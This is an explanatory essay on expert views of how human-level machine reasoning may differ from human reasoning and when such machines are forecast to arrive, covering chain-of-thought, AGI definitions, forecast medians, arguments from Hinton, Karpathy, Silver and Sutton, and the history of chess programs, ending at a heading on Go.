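# How AI experts expect human-like machine reasoning to differ from human reasoning, and when they expect it

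## What is being compared and what is being dated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds. One of its oldest aims is a single machine that could do all of that work, from proving theorems to running a business to learning an unfamiliar trade. Many researchers think such a machine is possible, and many of them expect it to reach its answers differently than a person would. Their estimates of when it will be built differ by decades. To follow either discussion, a reader needs to know what counts as reasoning, what it means for two reasoners to differ, which machine a forecast is about, and what a forecaster means by naming a year.

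### Reasoning in words

Reasoning is reaching a conclusion from what one already knows through intermediate steps. For example, people reason when they work out that the last bus has gone because it leaves at eleven and the clock shows ten past, but not when they simply see it leave.

Most of the present debate concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Its developers tune those numbers until the network predicts text well. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the main training task as next-token prediction, which means using the text so far to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. To answer, the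 model produces one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next.

Early models did poorly on problems with several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) offered a simple remedy, which was to put a few worked examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model) so that the model writes out its own steps before it answers. The paper calls a connected series of steps towards an answer a chain of thought. In the stock example, which also appears in the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The chain of thought says that Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 plus 6 is 11. An ordinary prompt would show only the question and the answer, 11.

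*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the method raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. This is partly because a standard network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that writes more tokens before it answers does more calculation on the problem.

Developers have since trained language models to write out intermediate steps before answering, without needing worked examples in the prompt. These are called reasoning models. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises the views of an expert panel that reports on the field every five years. The panel thinks limits on data and computing power are pushing the frontier of AI towards this kind of reasoning and towards computation while the model is answering.

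The reasoning steps that a model writes out are still output. The network produces each token through internal arithmetic, which the written steps need not describe. For example, the line "2 cans of 3 make 6" does not show how the network got 6. Intermediate steps that stay in the network's internal numbers are called latent reasoning.

### Three levels at which two reasoners can differ

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any information-processing system. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the steps the system takes and how it represents information (a number, for example, can be written in Roman or Arabic numerals). The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. Ku and colleagues apply all three levels to language models.

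A child, a pocket calculator and a simple binary circuit can all multiply 17 by 24 and get 408. They are the same at the computational level, but each uses a different procedure. The child, who has learned long multiplication, uses a memorised times table to work out 4 times 17 and writes 68, then works out 20 times 17, writes 340, and adds the two lines. A typical calculator has no times table. It adds 17 to a running total four times, shifts the 17 one decimal place to make 170, and adds that twice. The binary circuit uses the fact that 17 is 16 plus 1. It shifts the binary digits of 24 four places to the left, which gives 384, and adds 24.

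The hardware also differs, since the child uses neurons and a pencil while the calculator uses transistors. This does not by itself show that they follow different steps, because a patient child could carry out the calculator's procedure on paper. Getting the same answer does not show that they follow the same steps either.

If the answers agree, evidence about how they were reached has to come from elsewhere, mostly from errors and timing. A child who misremembers seven fours as 27 will get 407, but the calculator can't make that error because it doesn't use a multiplication table. Multiplying 17 by 99 takes the calculator eighteen additions, while a person who notices that 99 is one short of 100 can just subtract 17 from 1,700. Cognitive psychologists have used error patterns and reaction times for decades to infer how people think, and Ku and colleagues argue for using the same tools on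 machines.

One of their examples comes from a 2024 study by McCoy and colleagues, who asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. A person counting one by one might lose track, but would hardly do so that much more often at 29 than at 30. The likely explanation is that 30 appears more often in written text, so a network trained to predict text is biased towards it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these figures don't show how well current ones count, but one can still infer from such uneven errors that a model is using a different procedure from a person's.

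Some language model errors, however, resemble human ones. People tend to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and language models show the same bias. GPT-4's probability estimates also broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do. It is unclear how much this proves, because a network that learned from human writing could have picked up the results of a human bias without the mental process that produces it.

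A structural difference is a difference at Marr's middle level, in steps or representations. It is easy to confuse with uneven ability, often called jaggedness, where a machine does very well at some tasks and fails at others that people find easier. Jaggedness is a pattern in results that gives a reason to suspect a structural difference, but people have uneven abilities too.

### Which machine the forecast is about

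Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers broadly agree on this but differ on the details. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the goal as a system with all human cognitive capabilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match a well-educated adult in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from reliability comparable to a human's to outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

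The research group AI Impacts uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in its long-running series of surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), say HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to exclude tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

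Other researchers have used the name HLMI for something easier. In the questionnaire that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent out in 2012 and 2013, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, HLMI only had to handle most professions as well as a typical human. The definition in *High-level machine intelligence*, from a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, falls in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has one of the more demanding definitions for office work, requiring a commercially available system with a ceiling on its running cost.

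| Source and term | Which work | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, HLMI | Most human professions | A typical human | No condition |
| GovAI, HLMI | Almost all economically relevant tasks | The median human | No condition |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Every task, physical ones included | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| *A Definition of AGI*, AGI | Ten areas of cognition | A well-educated adult | No condition |
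| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile | At most five times human labour |

Suppose a forecaster expects some system to match an educated adult in all ten areas of cognition in 2029. By 2033, she expects a commercial system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk occupation, at four times the cost of employing them. She doesn't expect robots that can rewire an old house for less than an electrician charges until 2045. Asked when AGI will arrive, she would answer 2029 under the definition in *A Definition of AGI*, 2033 under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and 2045 under the AI Impacts definition of HLMI. Her answers span sixteen years only because the definitions differ.

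The wording of a question can change the forecast date even when the milestone barely changes. In the newest AI Impacts survey, the year forecast for a 50% chance was 2042 for machines that do every task and 2098 for machines that can fill every occupation, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Yet an occupation is not much more than a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in the previous round and say they do not know what causes it.

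The best systems of late 2026 complete AI research and development tasks that take human experts hours to days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and staff at the leading companies hand core parts of that work to teams of AI systems. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve.

Whether this already amounts to AGI depends on who is asked and how. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll loosely defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan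 to climb into it, but once the mist starts to thicken, they can argue for an hour about whether they are inside.

### What a forecaster means by a year

A timeline is a forecast of when some stated level of ability will arrive. Behind the single year that gets into the headlines there is normally a spread of probabilities. Here is one with invented numbers, as a forecaster might write it down at the end of 2026:

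| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| 2031 | 6% | 58% |
| 2032 | 5% | 63% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 17% | 80% |
| 2041 to 2060 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year, or mode, is 2027, which has only a 20% chance but more than any other year. Her median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes one half. Both are accurate summaries. The median is later than the mode because the probability is concentrated in the early years and then declines over decades, since arrival cannot happen before the present but can always take longer than expected. Her forecast has no average date because she gives some probability to "never".

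Mixing up the most likely year and the median has caused confusion. When the scenario *AI 2027* came out in 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had 2027 as his most likely year and 2028 as his median, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a newer median and reported the whole difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) tries to correct this mistake.

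Ord objects to forecasts given as a single number, because a listener who hears "four years" takes it to mean three to five. In early 2026, Kokotajlo put an 80% probability on AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arriving between 2027 and some point after 2050. Two forecasters whose medians are fifteen years apart may still have ranges that overlap substantially.

A group's median can be the middle one of its members' answers, or it can come from pooling their probability curves. Grace and colleagues pool the curves. They fit one to each respondent's answers, average them, and take the year at which the average reaches 50%.

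Forecasts also depend on the conditions attached to them. The AI Impacts question about HLMI includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", which excludes wars and, on a natural reading, a deliberate halt to research. Such a condition can matter a lot. If the numbers in the table hold only when nobody slows AI down, the forecaster also has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If she gives a 30% chance to one that would rule out arrival before 2035, her chance of arrival by the end of 2030 drops from 52% to about 36%, and her median moves to some time after 2032, even though her view of the technology is the same.

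The Forecasting Research Institute set a different kind of condition by asking its panel to name a year for AGI on the assumption that it comes before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The published expert median is therefore the year by which the panel sees roughly a 40% chance of AGI, and the year by which it sees a 50% chance is later.

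## Arguments from hardware, training and language that general AI would not reason as people do

Researchers who expect a general AI to think differently from a person usually argue from how developers build it. Geoffrey Hinton argues from the hardware, Andrej Karpathy from the training, and David Silver and Richard Sutton from the language in which current models write out their reasoning. These differences between machines and people are real, but it is less clear that they extend to Marr's middle level, the steps and representations that lead to an answer.

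### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton, a computer scientist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. A network's knowledge is in its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Hinton argues roughly as follows:

1. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on many different machines.
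2. Identical copies can therefore study different data, average the changes that each would make to the weights, and all end up with what any of them learned.
3. An analog system such as a brain depends on the quirks of its own hardware. Its knowledge dies with it, and until then it can teach only by getting others to imitate its outputs, which is slow.
4. So digital systems can pool knowledge on a scale that people cannot.

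Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two digital agents that average their weights can share a billion bits, ten million times as much, according to a summary of one of his talks on the website Stellar Moments. In an interview clip, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he imagines copies of a model with a trillion connections exchanging something like a trillion bits, which makes the ratio ten billion. The size of the imagined model probably explains why he speaks of "millions of times" in some lectures and "billions of times" in others. Stellar Moments also records his example of a thousand students who each take one course at a university and share weights as they go. After a few years, all of them know the content of all thousand courses.

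The comparison of bits is weaker than it looks because it sets the information a listener gets from a sentence (100 bits) against the size of the message one copy of a model sends another (a trillion bits). Suppose a copy reads a book whose text compresses to about two million bits, then computes a change to each of its trillion weights. Everything in that update came from the book or from weights the other copies already had, so it can't give them more information about the world than the book would have.

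Ten thousand copies of a system can read ten thousand books in the time one copy needs to read one, and afterwards each copy benefits from all of them. A person who receives ten thousand books still has to read them. The advantage Hinton describes still holds after the correction, but it is an advantage in how fast a system can learn.

Hinton's argument gives a good reason to expect a machine that knows far more than any person, but that machine might still reason from what it knows by familiar steps. Developers average weight changes across copies of a model during training, after every small batch of data. Once they release the model, its weights normally stay fixed while it answers. Two copies working together on a problem typically send each other text, much as two colleagues would.

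Hinton seems to think general AI would reason as people do, at least with language. In his abstract for a June 2025 talk, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he calls AI models "alien beings" but holds that they understand language in much the same way as people do.

Hinton told Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that a person lives for about two billion seconds and has around 100 trillion connections in the brain, or about 50,000 connections for every second of life. The largest language models have about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples, so they have less than one connection per example. A language model therefore has to fit far more experience into far fewer connections than a brain does.

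Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, which works out for all the weights at once whether a small increase or decrease in each would improve the output. Hinton thinks that this method suits the model's situation and that the brain may use a different one. Two learners in such different situations could easily learn different representations of the same facts. He treats this as an open question, though, and believes the two kinds of learning are quite similar at a very abstract level.

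### Animals, ghosts and uneven ability

Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later worked on self-driving at Tesla. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Karpathy describes today's research as summoning ghosts, by which he means imperfect replicas made out of humanity's documents. He filled in the reasoning a month or so later in *The space of minds*. Put as premises and a conclusion, it is:

1. What a mind is good at depends on the pressures that shaped it.
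2. Evolution shaped animals in a world full of different dangers, where failing at any one task could mean death. This favoured broad competence.
3. Developers shape a language model mostly by having it imitate human text, then by rewarding it for solving set problems, and increasingly by keeping the versions that users like best. Failing at something outside that list costs the model nothing.
4. So a language model is a different kind of intelligence from an animal, and its abilities will be much more uneven.

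Karpathy's favourite illustration is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so the ability must come largely from evolution. A language model gets its head start from initial training on text, a process he calls "our crappy evolution".

People noticed the unevenness this argument predicts long before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to people because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining them, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are still bad at it. If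 so, how hard a task feels to people doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to build a machine that can do it.

Moravec explains which tasks are hard for machines by how long humans have had the skill, and Karpathy by how the machine was trained, so their predictions sometimes differ. For instance, language models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry". On Moravec's account, spelling should be easy for a machine because it is only a few thousand years old. On Karpathy's account, a model can fail if its training never made letter-counting matter, and should stop failing once developers make it matter. Karpathy said in April 2026 that developers had since patched the problem.

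He gave more examples in that talk. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026) reproduces it in a transcript that a language model cleaned up and Karpathy checked. OpenAI's GPT-4 played chess much better than its predecessor, which Karpathy attributes to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had decided to add, rather than to a general gain in intelligence, as some people assumed. He also said that a leading model, asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, might recommend walking because the distance is so short, even though a model of the same quality can reorganise a program of 100,000 lines.

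The summary at the top of that page gives a rough formula for where abilities will peak. It multiplies how easily a computer can check the answers, how much attention developers gave the task in training, how well the data cover it, and how much money it is worth. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and doesn't predict which ones are hard. That objection doesn't apply here, because Karpathy treats what researchers choose to work on as part of the explanation.

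Outsiders can seldom test the formula, because developers rarely publish what they trained a model on. One can always explain a model's success at a task by supposing that it was trained on that task, and its failure by supposing that it wasn't. The chess example is useful because Karpathy names a specific change in the training data that came before the improvement.

A model's odd mistakes are also weaker evidence than they seem that it reasons differently from people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. They recognize a familiar question and miss the wrong name. A model that recommends walking to the car wash to get a car washed may be doing something similar.

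Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer, raised a different objection with Karpathy in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The human genome is about three gigabytes, far too small to specify every connection in a brain. At one bit each, 100 trillion connections would take 12,500 gigabytes. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gives a smaller figure for the genome in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, saying that it compresses to 700 megabytes, of which a few hundred at most relate to the development of the nervous system. People therefore can't have inherited a stock of knowledge like the one a model gets from training on text. Patel suggests that evolution gave them a procedure for acquiring knowledge instead.

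Karpathy largely agreed. He replied that training on text both fills the network with knowledge and builds small internal procedures for solving problems, and that the knowledge may be hindering the network. He would like to remove most of that knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

Patel's objection weakens the comparison between evolution and training on text, but it doesn't weaken Karpathy's conclusion and arguably supports it. If people start with a good way of learning and few facts, while a model starts with a huge stock of facts and whatever procedures it picked up in training, the two have even less in common than the zebra example implies.

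Karpathy thinks that further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or that they might drift further away and end up being to animals what planes are to birds. He also sees some surprising resemblances to human memory. He compares what a model retains from training to a person's hazy memory of something they read a year ago, and the text in front of it to short-term memory. According to Patel's figures, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for about 0.07 bits per token read. While the same model is working on a text, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much.

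Reward training could make machine reasoning more or less like human reasoning. In his review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes how models rewarded only for right answers in mathematics and programming came to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back over their work, as people do. The problems may require these methods, in which case any good reasoner would arrive at them. But because only the final answer is rewarded, a model that reached it by less human steps would earn the same reward.

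### Thinking without words

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and getting rewards. Silver led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo. Both distrust human data as a foundation for AI. As Karpathy reports, Sutton regards even a model that starts from human text and continues with reinforcement learning as off course, because of the human bias it begins with. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton extend this to the medium in which a model reasons:

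1. Current models reason by writing out steps in human language. With enough steps, this can in principle carry out any computation.
2. Many other media could do so too, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if human language were the most efficient.
3. A system that learns from the results of its own actions, and not just from human examples, can discover better ones.
4. So powerful systems will probably come to think in forms that are not human language. These might be symbols of their own or continuous quantities.

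They also argue from history that a machine trained to imitate human thinking 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get past the ideas of their time, people had to interact with the world through experiments that could prove those ideas wrong.

The usual candidate for a better medium is the network's own internal numbers, as in latent reasoning. To see what it changes, take a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers (a vector is just a list of numbers). These are roughly the dimensions of the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 32 layers. An ordinary reasoning model produces each token like this:

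1. It looks up the vector that stands for the latest token.
2. The vector passes through the 32 layers, each of which adjusts it using information from the earlier text.
3. The network uses the final vector to give each of the 128,000 tokens a probability.
4. The program running the model picks one token and adds it to the text.
5. The model looks up the vector for that token, and the cycle starts again.

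A latent reasoner skips the third and fourth steps. It feeds the final vector back in as the next input, in place of a word's vector. After several rounds, it goes back to producing words and gives its answer.

The vector can hold far more information than a token. A token carries at most 17 bits, because 17 yes-or-no questions can distinguish 131,072 possibilities, slightly more than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the computer stores each of the vector's 4,096 numbers in 16 bits, as is common, the vector has room for 65,536 bits, or as much as about 3,900 tokens. In practice the network can't use all of that, since tiny changes in the numbers make little difference to what it does next, but even a small fraction would be much more than one token holds.

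An ordinary model does keep more than the word it chose. It stores information from every layer for each earlier token (the 320 kilobytes in Patel's example, which come from a larger Llama model) and uses it to produce the next one. A later token's tenth layer can use what earlier tokens' lower layers computed, but the last layer's output can reach the first layer only through the chosen word. If a calculation needs more than 32 steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to put something into words along the way, which latent reasoning makes unnecessary.

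In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason in vectors instead of words. They began with worked solutions in words and gradually replaced the written steps, starting with the first, with vectors fed back into the model. On logic puzzles that required searching through many possible chains of facts, the latent version got 97% right and the version that wrote its steps got 77.5%. They found signs that one vector could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence has to state just one. On school-level math problems, the version that wrote its steps did better, with about 43% right against 34%. The experiment supports Silver and Sutton for one kind of problem, in a very small model.

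The leading models of 2026 still reason in words, as far as their developers have disclosed. One practical reason is that human writing provides plentiful examples of reasoning in words but none of reasoning in vectors. Training on written steps also lets the computer process every position in the text at once, whereas a vector fed back into the model isn't available until the previous round has finished. Finally, small errors in a vector can build up over repeated rounds, but choosing a token replaces a slightly wrong vector with the exact one for that token.

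Written reasoning can drift from ordinary prose. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewards alone, the model mixed languages within a single chain of thought. The developers then added a reward for sticking to one language, and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it slightly lowered performance. One would expect such a drop if the most readable way of reasoning isn't quite the most effective.

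It is far from clear that people think in words, which leaves a gap in the argument. In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review studies of people who have lost most of their language through brain damage, some of whom can still do arithmetic, play chess and solve logic problems. If that is typical, a machine that reasons by writing sentences to itself already does something people mostly don't. Switching to vectors would make its reasoning harder for people to read, but could bring it closer to the way a brain works, where many neurons are active at once and the result doesn't have to be put into words.

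### The claim that language models do not reason at all

Hinton, Karpathy, Silver and Sutton all assume that there is some kind of machine thinking to compare with human thinking. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) reject this assumption in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk in which each step is a token sampled from the model's probabilities. They argue that no part of this procedure selects for truth, that false continuations come from the same distribution as true ones, and that an apparent conclusion is only the point where the walk stopped.

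They then divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that the model does not truly perform any of them. They see gaps in its grounding in the world, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of its own errors, and values. For example, a person who hears "say that again and see what happens" picks up the threat from the speaker's voice and face, while a model that gets only the transcript may take the words as a neutral remark. They think larger models would not help, because such models do the same thing more smoothly.

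In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about abduction, which is inference from an observation to a likely explanation, as when someone comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. Language models are good at producing such explanations. Floridi and colleagues hold that this is because human texts are full of them, and that the models propose explanations without checking them against anything. They acknowledge that other researchers credit language models with an implicit model of the world and some limited reasoning within it.

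Hinton replies, in the interview with Mounk, that the critics misunderstand prediction. He argues that if the text is a question and the next word begins the answer, a system can't predict that word well without understanding the question. One could also predict the next word from a table of common phrases, such as "chips" after "fish and", but he considers this a poor method.

The arithmetic supports his point about the table. With 128,000 possible tokens there are about 10<sup>51</sup> sequences of ten tokens, and Llama 3 trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens in all. Nearly every passage longer than a sentence or two is new to the model, so it has to compute the probabilities afresh. The random-walk description covers only what happens after that. Any reasoning would be in the computation that produces the probabilities, or in the model's use of steps it has already written, and the description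 doesn't settle whether either involves reasoning. One could also describe a person's speech by giving a probability for each next word based on what they had said so far, but that wouldn't show whether they were thinking.

Hinton's reply also goes too far if he means that good prediction proves understanding in the human sense. A calculator gives the right answer to 17 times 24 without understanding multiplication as a person does. Good performance on new questions shows that the network computes something useful, but researchers have to look inside it to find out what, as some have done with models that add two numbers.

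The point about truth is also weaker than it was. It applies to a model that has only learned to imitate text, but reward training on mathematics and programming does separate right from wrong, because it adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely. Programming systems now also run their code, see which tests fail and try again, which is a form of checking. Floridi and colleagues anticipate this and say that if a model needs another system to check its output, that supports their point. But people check their sums on paper and their theories with instruments, and nobody concludes that they weren't reasoning. The objection remains stronger in areas such as history or personal advice, where no automatic test can show that the model was wrong.

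### Why machine reasoning might resemble human reasoning after all

Language models can be expected to reason somewhat like people because they learn from human writing. Proofs, recipes, court judgments and homework solutions all record human reasoning step by step, and a network trained to predict them improves by learning the patterns they follow. Karpathy, who calls language models ghosts, describes them as "muddled" because so much humanity went into them. The resemblance has limits, since people write down a tidied version of how they reached a conclusion and leave out most of the false starts, so a model can most easily copy the way people present their reasoning.

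A bolder idea is that networks end up alike because they are all learning about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks get larger and train on more varied tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from.

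To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each image, they found the other images whose vectors were closest to it in the vision model, then checked how many of their captions were also closest to the image's caption in the language model. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. The researchers left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

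Later results are mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate one text model's vectors into another's without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible unless the two models arranged their vectors similarly. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

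There is decent evidence that different networks come to group things in similar ways. Some of this similarity may come from the data rather than the world, because people took the photographs, chose what to put in them and wrote the captions. These studies also compare machines with other machines, and networks could converge on groupings that no human brain shares. Even two reasoners with the same representations can use them differently. The child and the calculator both used decimal digits to multiply 17 by 24, but they followed different procedures.

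## Chess and Go programs, and the forecasts made about them

Board games are an older test of such arguments than language models. In the 1950s researchers forecast when a computer would beat the world chess champion, and they had definite ideas about how a good program would play. The win came thirty years after their deadline, from a program that did not play as people do. But in Go, an East Asian board game with far more possible moves, the machine won about eight years sooner than a leading Go programmer had guessed.

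### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner speech to the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and the two of them, both founders of AI research, published it as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). A blog post, Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), reprints the four predictions. Within ten years:

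1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon and Newell also expected that machines would "in a visible future" handle the whole range of problems that people do, but they gave no year.

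Simon and Newell didn't specify a method in their chess prediction, but the rest of the speech suggests one. They thought they were learning how people solve problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and that computers could use heuristics too. They already had a program that proved theorems, and they were using it to predict how people would behave on the same problems.

With Cliff Shaw they wrote a chess program along these lines, described in Rushton and Marsland's *Current Chess Programs* (1973). A first routine picked the goals that mattered in the position and ranked them. Each goal had its own procedure for proposing moves. The program checked proposed moves by following the line of play until no goal required urgent action, and it played the first move that scored above a set threshold. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* calls this "highly selective humanoid search". Its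 designers never developed the program far, but when people worked through its rules by hand, it seemed to choose opening moves for much the same reasons as chess players.

The deadline passed in 1967. Five years later, the programs that Rushton and Marsland surveyed had ratings of about 1200 to 1500, the level of a weak amateur. They blamed this weakness on the scoring functions that nearly all of the programs used to judge positions. They compared a program that relies on one to a small girl lost in a cornfield who examines the stalks around her and never sees over the top. They thought a program would need goals and the ability to learn before it could play at master level.

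Their own survey contained a hint that they were wrong about scoring functions. TECH, a program written as a baseline for others to beat, searched every line to a fixed depth and judged the resulting positions mainly by counting the pieces left. It came second in a national computer championship, ahead of programs with far more chess knowledge. Programs that searched only selected moves kept discarding good ones along with bad ones, and as computers got faster, checking nearly every move became safer.

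### How Deep Blue and a human master choose a move

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It was an exhibition match, so Deep Blue never held the title. In outline, it chose a move like this:

1. It looked the position up in a library of openings and, if it found a stored move, played it.
2. Otherwise it generated its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on.
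3. At the end of each line it scored the position, adding up points for material, the safety of the king, the pawn structure and many other features.
4. It worked back from the ends of the lines, assuming that each player would always pick the move that was best for that player.
5. It played the move with the best resulting score.

The fourth step is the minimax algorithm. Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* explains that the best chess programs combined it with a shortcut. Suppose Deep Blue has found a move that leaves it a pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. It then examines a second move, and the first reply it looks at wins Deep Blue's knight for nothing. It can stop examining the second move, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move any better for Deep Blue.

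*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two commentaries on the match. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan put Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata gave 18 billion positions in the three minutes available for an average move, or 100 million a second. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so 18 billion positions would cover every line only six or seven moves deep, counting both players' moves. Simon and Munakata estimated that, with Deep Blue's shortcuts, the search had to follow only four or five moves from each position.

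According to Schaeffer (2001) in *A Gamut of Games*, a person looks at about two positions a second. At that rate, a person looks at 360 positions in three minutes, while Deep Blue examined 50 million times as many. Simon and Munakata thought a human player almost never considers more than 1,000 branches before moving.

Masters manage with so few because they recognise familiar arrangements of pieces, which suggest moves. In 1973 Simon and William Chase showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master could put back about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, leaving few familiar patterns to recognise, the master's advantage almost disappeared.

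Simon and Munakata concluded that most of Deep Blue's improvement between its 1996 loss to Kasparov and its win the following year came from chess knowledge that IBM's team had added with a grandmaster's help, rather than from greater speed. IBM had doubled the computer's speed in that time. If each position leads to four or five others, doubling the speed lets the search go only about half a move deeper. Yet grandmasters saw a marked change in its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position.

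This is a good argument about one year's improvement, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue's method was human. If the machine had kept all of its knowledge but could examine only 360 positions, it would almost certainly have lost. Simon and Munakata themselves described its basic strategy as "not meant to imitate a human".

Asked about the chess prediction in an exchange published as Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, since a computer took forty years to beat the champion instead of ten, the theorem was also decades late, and most psychological theories still don't take the form of programs. Experts could also be too cautious, even about the near future. Seirawan had expected Kasparov to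 win the 1997 match "quite easily".

### Go and learned judgement

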